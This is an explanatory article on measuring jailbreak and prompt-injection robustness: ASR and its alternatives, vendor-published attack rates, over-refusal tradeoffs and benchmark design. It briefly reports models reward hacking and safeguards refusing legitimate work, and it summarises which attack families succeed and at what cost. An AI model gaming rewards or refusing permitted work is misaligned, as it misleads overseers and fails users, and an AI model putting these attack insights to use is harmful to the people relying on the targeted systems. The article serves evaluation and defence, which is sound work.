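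EVUS rises with both the harm in each response and how quickly attacks succeed, and it doesn't jump at a threshold. Suppose one response in a thousand is harmful and the rest score 0. If the score for the harmful responses rises from 0.500 to 0.501, the ASR within 1,024 attempts jumps from 0% to 64%, while EVUS moves from 0.1873 to 0.1877.

EVUS is less successful against false positives, which the paper also lists among the flaws of ASR. If a judge wrongly gives 0.9 to one harmless response in a hundred, a target that never helps anyone would have an EVUS of about 0.73 over 512 responses. This is lower than the ASR of 99%, but still far too high.

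EVUS is also a single number, so different weaknesses can produce similar values. Over 1,024 responses, a target that gives mildly harmful answers (0.25) a tenth of the time has an EVUS of 0.248, while one that gives much more harmful answers (0.75) once in a thousand tries has an EVUS of 0.281. Like ASR at k, EVUS doesn't account for how much computation each response took. The researchers used EVUS while developing their own attack but report their main results as ASRs, with a strict threshold of 0.8 to reduce false positives.

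### How StrongREJECT marks an answer

StrongREJECT is a published set of instructions for judging jailbreaks. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. As Nguyen and colleagues restate it, the formula is

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks for a phishing email and the model writes a detailed but slightly unconvincing draft. The judge gives it 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, so the score is 1 × (4 + 3 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.625.

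Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, so the two ratings must add up to at least 7. The phishing draft, which scores 0.625, passes and counts as much as a flawless one with a score of 1. A draft with two ratings of 3 scores 0.5 and counts as a complete failure. With a threshold of 0.8, the ratings would have to add up to at least 9, and the phishing draft would fail too.

Reporting the average score as well would keep some of this information, but the average can't replace the ASR. If ten of 100 goals get perfect answers and the other 90 get refusals, the average is 0.10. It is also 0.10 if 80 goals get nearly useless answers that each score 0.125. The ASR is 10% in the first case and 0% in the second, and an attacker would much prefer the first.

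The rubric doesn't measure how much harm an answer could do. Complete guides to picking a bicycle lock and to poisoning a water supply can both score 1. The judge also rates how convincing an answer is, but a convincing answer may not work. Nguyen and colleagues caution that studies of such judges don't establish that an automated score measures real harm.

### Weighting each success by its harm

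A standard way to include severity is to calculate the expected harm per attack:

expected harm = Σ frequency × severity × ASR

The sum runs over the attack families. Frequency is the share of attacks that use a given family, and severity is the average harm from one successful attack in that family.

Suppose a company's customer-service assistant faces 1,000 attacks a month. In 950 of them, the attacker tries to make it write something embarrassing, and each success costs the company about $10. In the other 50, the attacker tries to extract customer records, and each success costs about $5,000.

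| | ASR, embarrassing text | ASR, customer records | Expected successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 20% | 2% | 191 | $6,900 |
| Model F | 5% | 10% | 52.5 | $25,475 |

Model F has the better resistance score, 94.8 against 80.9, but its expected harm is almost four times as high. Nearly all of that harm comes from about five leaks of customer records.

The result depends on the severity figures. F is the better choice if a leak is less than about 36 times as severe as an embarrassing reply, and E is better if it is more severe than that. A company with good records of past incidents may be able to tell which applies. Without such records, it has to rely on judgment.

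*LLM evaluation* (2025), an article that the security company F5 has since updated, describes two common sources of such judgments. One is a rating of likelihood and impact from one to five, which F5 associates with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The other is a community vote, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, uses for its list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but F5 says, without citing figures, that it wouldn't be among the top ten in real incidents.

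Using a five-point scale can by itself change which model looks safer. If the company gives an embarrassing reply an impact of 1 and a leak an impact of 5, the 500-fold difference in cost becomes fivefold. Model E's total is then 195 and Model F's is 72.5, so F looks safer. Such ratings are fine for sorting risks into rough groups, but multiplying them treats them as measured amounts.

People can also disagree about whose losses to include. The $5,000 covers the company's losses from a leak, but the customers whose records leak would presumably want theirs counted too.

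Expected harm is even harder to estimate for rare disasters, where the uncertainty in the ASR matters more than the estimate itself. If a successful attack of some kind could do $10 million of damage and all 100 test attempts fail, the estimated expected harm is zero. But 100 failures can't rule out a true success rate of 3%, which would mean an expected loss of $300,000 per attempt.

### F5's two security indices

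F5 publishes two indices, scored from 0 to 100, intended to include some of what ASR leaves out. F5 introduces them by objecting that ASR counts every attack equally, as if getting past a bicycle lock were the same as compromising nuclear launch codes.

The Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) scores models on the severity of a successful attack, its complexity, and the "defensive breaking point", which F5 defines as the easiest route to a successful attack and the least computing power it requires. A model that can be broken with a simple request should therefore score lower than one that can be broken only with an elaborate attack, even if both attacks succeed.

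The Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) is for whole systems, including the tools and stored data around a model. Automated attackers probe the system, learn from their failures and try again over many turns. The score has three components:

- Required sophistication: how ingenious an attacker has to be.
- Defensive endurance: how long the system holds out against a persistent attacker.
- Counter-intelligence: how much a failed attack tells the attacker, such as what kind of filter blocked it.

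The last component is one thing ASR can't show. If a refusal reveals how the filter works, the attempt still counts as a failed attack, even though it makes the next one more likely to succeed. The two indices can also give conflicting results. F5 reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 did well on CASI but failed against the persistent automated attackers.

F5 says it publishes its scoring methods, but neither *LLM evaluation* nor the introduction to the indices gives an exact formula. Both name the components of the score without giving their weights or explaining how F5 turns "sophistication" into points. These descriptions aren't enough to recalculate a score or to derive an ASR from one.

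The missing formula matters more because F5 has a commercial interest. F5 sells a red-teaming product, F5 AI Red Team, and says the same approach informs both leaderboards. Outsiders have to take the scores on trust, though none of this shows that they are wrong.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a CASI score of 98.03. F5 gives xAI's Grok 4.5 a score of 45.20, well below the 70.28 of the earlier Grok 4.3. Comparisons between months are much less reliable, as the scores of four models in F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) and F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) suggest:

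| Model | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | 74.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 |

All four scores rose, and Grok 4.3's rose by 54 points. F5 doesn't explain why in either report. It seems unlikely that three developers all made their existing models safer in the same month, particularly as GLM-5.2 is open-weight and copies people have already downloaded don't change. F5 probably changed the attacks or the scoring. Anyone who compared Grok 4.3's July score with Grok 4.5's August score would conclude that the newer model was far more secure, but F5's August figures show the opposite.

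F5 Labs notes that the models at the top of the CASI board were also the most resistant to Adversarial Tales, a jailbreak that hides a harmful procedure in a short story and asks the model to analyse the plot. This is some support for the ranking. But the jailbreak's average ASR over 26 models was 71.3%, and even the lowest, for Claude Haiku 4.5, was 35%. That model's CASI score was 92.54, so a score above 90 doesn't mean that fewer than a tenth of attacks succeed.

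### A perfect score for refusing everything

Fable 5's high CASI score doesn't account for the legitimate requests that its safeguards flag. Anthropic suspended the model in June 2026 after researchers found a way to make it write code that exploits software flaws, and brought it back with a new safety classifier. According to F5 Labs, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests, but acknowledges that it also flags some legitimate coding requests.

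A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0% and a resistance score of 100, even though it is useless. Grading its responses more carefully doesn't reveal this problem, because every refusal scores zero on StrongREJECT and EVUS is also zero. Weighting by severity doesn't reveal it either, since the expected harm is zero whatever the weights. Detecting it requires a separate test with legitimate requests.

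Anthropic runs such a test on its models as coding agents. It has 61 malicious requests, such as help with malware, and 61 that the model should carry out, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Each request runs ten times. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives these results:

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% |
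| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% |

Sonnet 5 let through 7.63% of malicious requests, down from 23.40% for Sonnet 4.6, but it also failed to complete 8.45% of legitimate requests, up from 2.67%. Anthropic attributes the increase to more refusals. If 95% of requests like these came from honest users, Sonnet 5 would block about 79 more malicious requests in every 10,000 and fail to complete about 549 more legitimate ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage the 79 malicious requests would have done.

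Mythos Preview ranks best on the first column alone, but it completed the fewest legitimate requests. Mythos 5 completed almost all of them, and its refusal rate for malicious requests was only about two percentage points below Sonnet 5's. With 61 requests in each set, that gap is little more than one request, so the two models are practically level on refusals. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures, which suggests that a developer doesn't always have to give up one for the other.

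In Anthropic's test of ordinary chat requests, adding the system prompt from Claude.ai, its consumer service, raised Sonnet 5's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 96.65% to 99.20%. It also raised the refusal rate on sensitive but acceptable requests from 0.59% to 1.54%. A resistance score would show the improvement but not the additional refusals.

Sonnet 5 refused acceptable chat requests slightly more often than Sonnet 4.6. Most of the increase was in requests about explosives, where the model was sometimes too cautious about safety procedures and regulations. For someone who trains quarry workers, this is probably a bigger problem than you would expect from the average over 16 policy areas.

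### Agents that can't do the attacker's task

A model can also have a low ASR because it isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. In Agent Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues combine resistance with usefulness in a measure they call Net Resilient Performance:

NRP = performance without an attack × (1 − ASR)

Performance without an attack is the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent uses all the tools it needs. The published scores match this formula. For GPT-4o, 79% × (1 − 0.6441) is 28.1%. (The exception is the "average" for all 13 models, 15.64%, which is the product of the two average rates. The actual mean of the 13 scores is 12.5%.)

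| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Resistance score | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 81.0 | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 79.7 | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 35.6 | 28.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.5% | 45.2 | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 43.6 | 43.6% |

Mixtral has the highest resistance score of the 13 models but completed no ordinary tasks. It ranks last on NRP, which would also give zero to a model that refuses everything.

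Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the highest NRP, which is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although more than half of the attacks succeeded against it. NRP multiplies the share of tasks an agent completes by the share of attacks it resists, so a high rate on one can offset a low rate on the other. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and resists 40% of attacks scores 36%, the same as one that completes 40% and resists 90%. A bank might reject the first agent as too easily attacked, while a hobbyist might reject the second because it fails too many tasks. For most purposes, it makes more sense to set a minimum for each rate.

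NRP also combines results from separate runs. The first rate comes from tasks without an attack, so NRP doesn't measure how often an agent under attack ignores the attacker and finishes the user's work. An agent that abandons the task as soon as it sees something suspicious gets full credit for resistance and no penalty for the unfinished work.

Refusals explain little of Mixtral's low ASR. On average, it refused about 8% of the tasks under attack and did what the attacker wanted in 19%. In the other 73% or so, it did neither. Since it couldn't complete ordinary tasks either, many of those attacks probably failed because Mixtral couldn't use the tools properly. But a mixed attack still succeeded 54.75% of the time, so inability isn't the whole explanation, and some of the attackers' tasks must have been easier than the users' tasks.

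Zhang and colleagues describe ASR across the 13 models as rising with ability and then falling. Weak models can't follow the attacker's instructions, stronger ones follow them too readily, and some of the strongest refuse more often. When the attacker's text was in the user's prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3% of the tasks and had an ASR of 98%, while GPT-4o refused 20% and had an ASR of 60%. The fall is less certain than the rise, because GPT-4o still had the second-highest average ASR of all the models.

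Developers can separate inability from refusal by testing a version of the model with little or no safety training. Anthropic did this with two simulated political influence campaigns, each with 70 criteria for success. In the campaign to discourage voting, this version of Sonnet 5 met 50.8% of the criteria, compared with 41.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 73.3% for Opus 4.8. The fully trained models refused almost from the start, so their low success rate comes mainly from refusal rather than inability.

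If the version without safety training had also failed, testers could learn very little about the safeguards from the low rate. The model would be harmless for now, but a more capable successor with the same safeguards could have a much higher ASR. Outside testers rarely have access to a version without safety training, but they can openly ask the agent, as its user, to do a harmless task that needs the same steps as the attack, such as sending a dummy file to an outside address. If the agent can't do that for its user, its failure to carry out the attack isn't evidence of resistance.

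## Reporting a profile instead of one number

A robustness profile is the set of ASRs for one target, broken down by attack family, harm category, number of attempts and safeguards. A company that uses a model to write code faces different risks from one that lets the same model operate a whole desktop, and a profile can give each the figure it needs. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the fuller published examples.

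### Claude Opus 4.6, from 100 to 21.4

Anthropic tested the model against indirect prompt injections from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that adapts to its target. These are some of the results with extended thinking on. The scores are calculated from the attack success rates (ASRs).

| Setting | Added safeguards | Attempts per goal | ASR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 200 | 0% | 100 |
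| Graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% | 82.2 |
| Graphical interface | Off | 200 | 78.6% | 21.4 |
| Graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% | 42.9 |

None of these four scores represents Opus 4.6 overall, and their average, 61.6, describes no user's situation. A company that lets the model control a desktop without added safeguards should plan around a score of 21.4 if attackers can keep trying, and around 82.2 if they get only one chance. The card also reports that attackers succeeded within ten attempts in 2.06% of 389 browser scenarios, and within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark for tool use.

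Anthropic replaced the attacker for the graphical interface with a stronger one because Opus 4.5 had reached an ASR of 0% against the old one. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also had an ASR of 0% against the old attacker, so its score on this surface, without safeguards and with 200 attempts, is either 100 or 21.4, depending on the attacker version. Differences between the attackers may also explain part of the gap between coding and computer use. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the figures in the table correctly, but mistakenly described them as the result of moving the "same attack" from coding to a graphical interface.

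The card doesn't give the number of goals behind these rates. Every rate at 200 attempts is a multiple of 1/40 for coding and of 1/14 for computer use, and Anthropic's later test of Opus 5 had 40 and 14 scenarios. If this test used the same numbers, 78.6% is 11 of 14, with a 95% interval of 52% to 92%, and the safeguards protected three more scenarios. The perfect coding score would be compatible with a true ASR of up to 7%.

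Anthropic also cautions that the computer-use test is harsher than real life, because the attacker is optimised against Claude and the model can always find the injection.

### What the developers published in 2026

VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection figures that four developers had published by the spring of 2026. The table adds two rows from other coverage and converts each figure into a score.

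| Developer and target | Test | Published figure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, adaptive attacker, safeguards off | 31.5% of attempts succeeded | 68.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, safeguards on | 0.5% | 99.5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors, known attacks | Robustness of 0.963 | 96.3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect injection tests | 3.77% | 96.2 |
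| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Email scenario, one adaptive attack | 53.6% | 46.4 |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | 97 AgentDojo tasks, guardrails on | 1.75% | 98.3 |

The figures in the last column don't form a ranking because they come from different tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on connectors, which link the model to outside services, using known attacks. Anthropic's attacker revised its injections based on the model's responses. Meta's figure measures how well two guardrails protect an agent on a public benchmark, where the ASR without them was 17.6%.

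Safeguards can even change which surface is weakest. Without them, 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in coding, far fewer than in the browser. With safeguards on, the coding rate was 2.09%, about four times the browser rate of 0.5%. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and that customers who reach the model through the programming interface (API) don't get the same protection.

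OpenAI's score of 0.963 was lower than the 0.998 for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.4-thinking. If the test was the same, the share of successful attacks rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

OpenAI has since published more results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the 3.77% for indirect injections and a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct ones, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, generated the direct attacks. It succeeded in 84% of unfamiliar scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so the 0.05% measures Sol's resistance to an attacker it was trained against and is much weaker evidence of its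 resistance to others.

The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) also reports a much higher rate for Sol, 20.0%, on Gray Swan's benchmark. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 3.77%, because the 20.0% is for 15 attempts. Sol's one-shot rate on that benchmark was close to OpenAI's figure, although the attacks were different.

For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, OpenAI claims significantly more robustness to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. That gives the direction of the change, but a buyer would still need to know the attack success rates, who the attackers were and how many attempts they made. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to an attack test in which no attack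 succeeds.

Google has tended to publish its rates in research papers. VentureBeat found no injection rate in the model card or safety framework for Gemini 3, only a claim of increased resistance. The Gemini 2.5 figure in the table comes from Google's 2025 paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. SecurityWeek reports that the same attack had succeeded 99.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0. For Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker-by-attacker results of Kurakin and colleagues are more informative than a single rate on a model card would be, but only buyers who know about the paper will see them.

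Outside testers can run the same test on every developer's models, as Gray Swan does in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest ASR for prompt injection, 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%. Google did far worse on reward hacking, exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this 62.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. A shared test makes the models comparable, but only for that attacker and budget. Argon did much worse in Google DeepMind's own test, where the attacker also ran on Argon and had far more attempts.

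### The Security Cube

These disclosures all describe how often attacks succeed. In *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys measured attacks by ASR alone. They propose a wider set of measures, the Security Cube, which covers attacks, defences and judges.

| Part | Measure | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
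| Attack | Success rate | Successes ÷ attempts |
| Attack | Stability | Standard deviation of results over repeated trials |
| Attack | Transfer | ASR of the same prompts on a second model, alone and divided by the ASR on the first |
| Attack | Concentration | Each model's share of the attack's total ASR, squared and added up |
| Attack | Depth of disruption | Distance between the model's average internal states for successful and failed prompts |
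| Attack | Overhead | Tokens (units of text) and seconds used |
| Defence | Success rate | (ASR without the defence − ASR with it) ÷ ASR without it |
| Defence | Usefulness | Change in performance on ordinary tasks |
| Defence | Overhead | Extra tokens, memory and time |
| Judge | Disagreement | Difference between the judge's ASR and the human ASR |
| Judge | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters |
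| Judge | Cost | Tokens per verdict |

Xu and colleagues tried 13 attacks on ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. One attack, LLM-Adaptive, had a mean ASR of about 58%, but it succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. The concentration measure partly reflects this split. With ten models, it ranges from 0.10, when an attack works equally well on all of them, to 1, when it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16, among the highest of the 13.

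ASR does not account for overhead, such as the number of tokens an attack uses. On Llama 3 8B, LLM-Adaptive succeeded 97% of the time and used an average of 444,005 tokens per goal. CodeAttacker, which hides the request in a programming task, succeeded 57.5% of the time with 889 tokens. LLM-Adaptive used about 500 times as many tokens for less than twice the success rate. A developer who ranked attacks by ASR would work on LLM-Adaptive first, although far more people could afford to run CodeAttacker.

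The stability score needs more care, because a low score is good for an attacker only if the ASR is high. Xu and colleagues report that ReNeLLM had the highest mean ASR, at 66.6%, but the worst stability score, at 0.44. They made ten prompts for each of 12 questions, and the printed scores match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share that succeeded. This is 0 whether all ten succeed or all ten fail. DrAttack therefore looks slightly more stable than ActorBreaker, with 0.12 against 0.15, although its mean ASR is 26% and ActorBreaker's is 61%.

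The defence success rate has a similar problem because it is relative. A defence that cuts the ASR from 80% to 40% scores 50%, and so does one that cuts it from 2% to 1%. The rate also depends on the model. SelfReminder, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt, cut the success of persuasion attacks by 94% on Llama 3 8B and by 1% on Mistral 7B. A judge can be unreliable even when the difference between two ASRs is small, as with OpenAI Moderation, so kappa is the better check for judges.

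### A minimum report

Few testers can fill in the whole Security Cube, and measuring internal states requires access that outsiders rarely have. A shorter report with eight fields would still prevent most of the misreadings described so far.

- Attack families and version. The change of attacker for Opus 4.6 shows why the version matters, and the grading needs a version too. The Decoder gave Opus 4.5 an ASR of 63% after 100 attempts, while the Opus 4.6 card gives the same model 16.5%, apparently on the same Gray Swan benchmark. In between, Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped reporting direct injections.
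- Goals per cell. A cell is one combination of conditions, such as role-play attacks with safeguards on. Printing "11 of 14" lets a reader see at once how much depends on each scenario.
- ASR at several values of k. These should include one attempt and the largest number the service would realistically allow. In the computer-use test, extended thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's one-shot ASR from 19.0% to 41.8%, but after 200 attempts the rate was 92.9% either way.
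- The judge and its error rates, measured on responses from this target.
- Safeguards and settings. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that turning on reasoning cut the multi-turn ASR of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. A rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" could be either.
- Intervals, which stop readers from treating a difference of one or two goals as a finding.
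- Worst-family and union ASR, because readers can't work out the union from the family rates.
- Performance on legitimate tasks. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards, the share of scenarios in which attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded went from 0.26% to 0.77%, or from one scenario to three. By ASR alone, the update made things slightly worse. But it also cut false alarms in real traffic to a fifteenth.

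The last field is easy to fill in with words instead of counts. Google DeepMind (2025) says training Gemini against injections didn't significantly affect its performance on normal tasks, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about refusals for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counts would let readers decide whether a change matters for their own use.

The filled-in example below uses invented data. The target is a chatbot with an input filter, and the tester tried the same 200 goals with every attack family. The judge is a trained classifier. When tested on attempts against this target, it caught 92 of 100 successes and wrongly counted 2 of 1,000 failures as successes.

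| Attack family | 1 attempt, filter on | 10 attempts, filter on (95% interval) | 10 attempts, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, version 2 | 2 (1%) | 6 (3%; 1–6%) | 24 (12%) |
| Encoding, version 1 | 6 (3%) | 12 (6%; 3–10%) | 70 (35%) |
| Multi-turn persuasion, version 3 | 16 (8%) | 50 (25%; 20–31%) | 64 (32%) |
| Worst family | 8% | 25% | 35% |
| Union of the three | 20 (10%) | 56 (28%; 22–35%) | 96 (48%) |

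With the filter on, the chatbot completed 188 of 200 legitimate requests (94%). With it off, it completed 196 (98%).

The filter stops most encoding attacks but few multi-turn ones, so the worst family changes when the filter is on. A developer who wants to improve the product should work on multi-turn persuasion next. If the judge's errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.2% produces a false success on about 2% of goals within ten attempts, so most of the 3% in the role-play row could be mistakes. A marketing department could truthfully claim a resistance score of 96 from the same data by averaging over the three families with one attempt and the filter on.

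### The case for a single number

A buyer has to choose a product, and a developer has to decide whether to release a model. To do either, somebody has to reduce the profile to a yes or no. Without a rule, they may do so in a hurry or under pressure to reach a particular answer. With a single score and a fixed formula, every model is at least judged the same way.

Long tables also make it easier to pick a convenient result. The Opus 4.6 card has about 30 injection rates for that model, from 0% to 85.7%, so admirers and critics can both quote an accurate figure that supports their view. In practice, VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.8 opened with the 31.5% browser rate without safeguards, while The Decoder's article on Opus 5 opened with the 0% rate with safeguards. Developers that publish many rates also give critics a worst one to quote, which they could avoid by publishing nothing.

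These are good reasons to have a decision rule, but the rule doesn't have to be an average. A company can set a limit for each attack family before it sees the results. Suppose the invented chatbot's owner allows an ASR of up to 10% for role-play and encoding and 20% for multi-turn persuasion, all within ten attempts, and requires the chatbot to complete at least 95% of legitimate requests. The chatbot fails on multi-turn persuasion and legitimate requests. The owner gets a clear answer and knows what to fix, and a strong result on role-play can't make up for a weak one elsewhere.

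The owner also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Encoding passes at 6%, but the upper end of its interval is 10.2%, just above the limit. One fewer success would have put it below the limit. Requiring the whole interval to be under the limit is safer, but some models that are good enough will then fail if the test is small.

Cisco, the networking company, proposes rules of this kind in the study that SC Media describes. Its researchers tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. They recommend publishing a rate for each attack strategy, holding back a model if its ASR rises by more than three points on the most successful techniques or subjects, and reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models exceeded the 15-point limit. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.1% in single-turn tests to 73.3%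 in multi-turn tests, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%.

The rule on gaps works only alongside a limit on the rates themselves, because a model that fails 60% of the time in both tests has no gap. The three-point rule needs large tests. If a model's true ASR stays at 16% and each version faces 100 independent attacks in a family, chance produces a rise of more than three points about one time in four. With 2,000 attacks per version, that happens less than one time in a hundred.

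A threshold can also serve as a minimum requirement rather than a measure of overall security. The research nonprofit FAR.AI takes this approach in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques against each of four models, across five domains, including biological weapons and cybersecurity. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none after spending more than $14,200.

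FAR.AI says that a model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure, but one that fails is open to attacks other developers already stop. A buyer can act on that. The cutoff still hides some differences, because a technique that works on 70% of the requests in a domain doesn't count. The search cost $14,200, so a better-funded or more inventive attacker might succeed.

VentureBeat advises buyers to send every vendor the same grid and to treat any surface without a published rate as untested. This reduces the advantage a vendor gets from publishing nothing.

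When a leaderboard or product page shows only one overall figure, the tester can print the worst cell beside it. With the filter on and ten attempts, the invented chatbot would get "89 overall, 75 against multi-turn persuasion". An index that includes more than ASR, such as F5's, could show a second figure in the same way. The pair is still easy to misuse if the tester leaves out a family or chooses a small k, and the worst result among many small cells may be partly due to chance. But a reader who sees both figures knows where the chatbot is weak.
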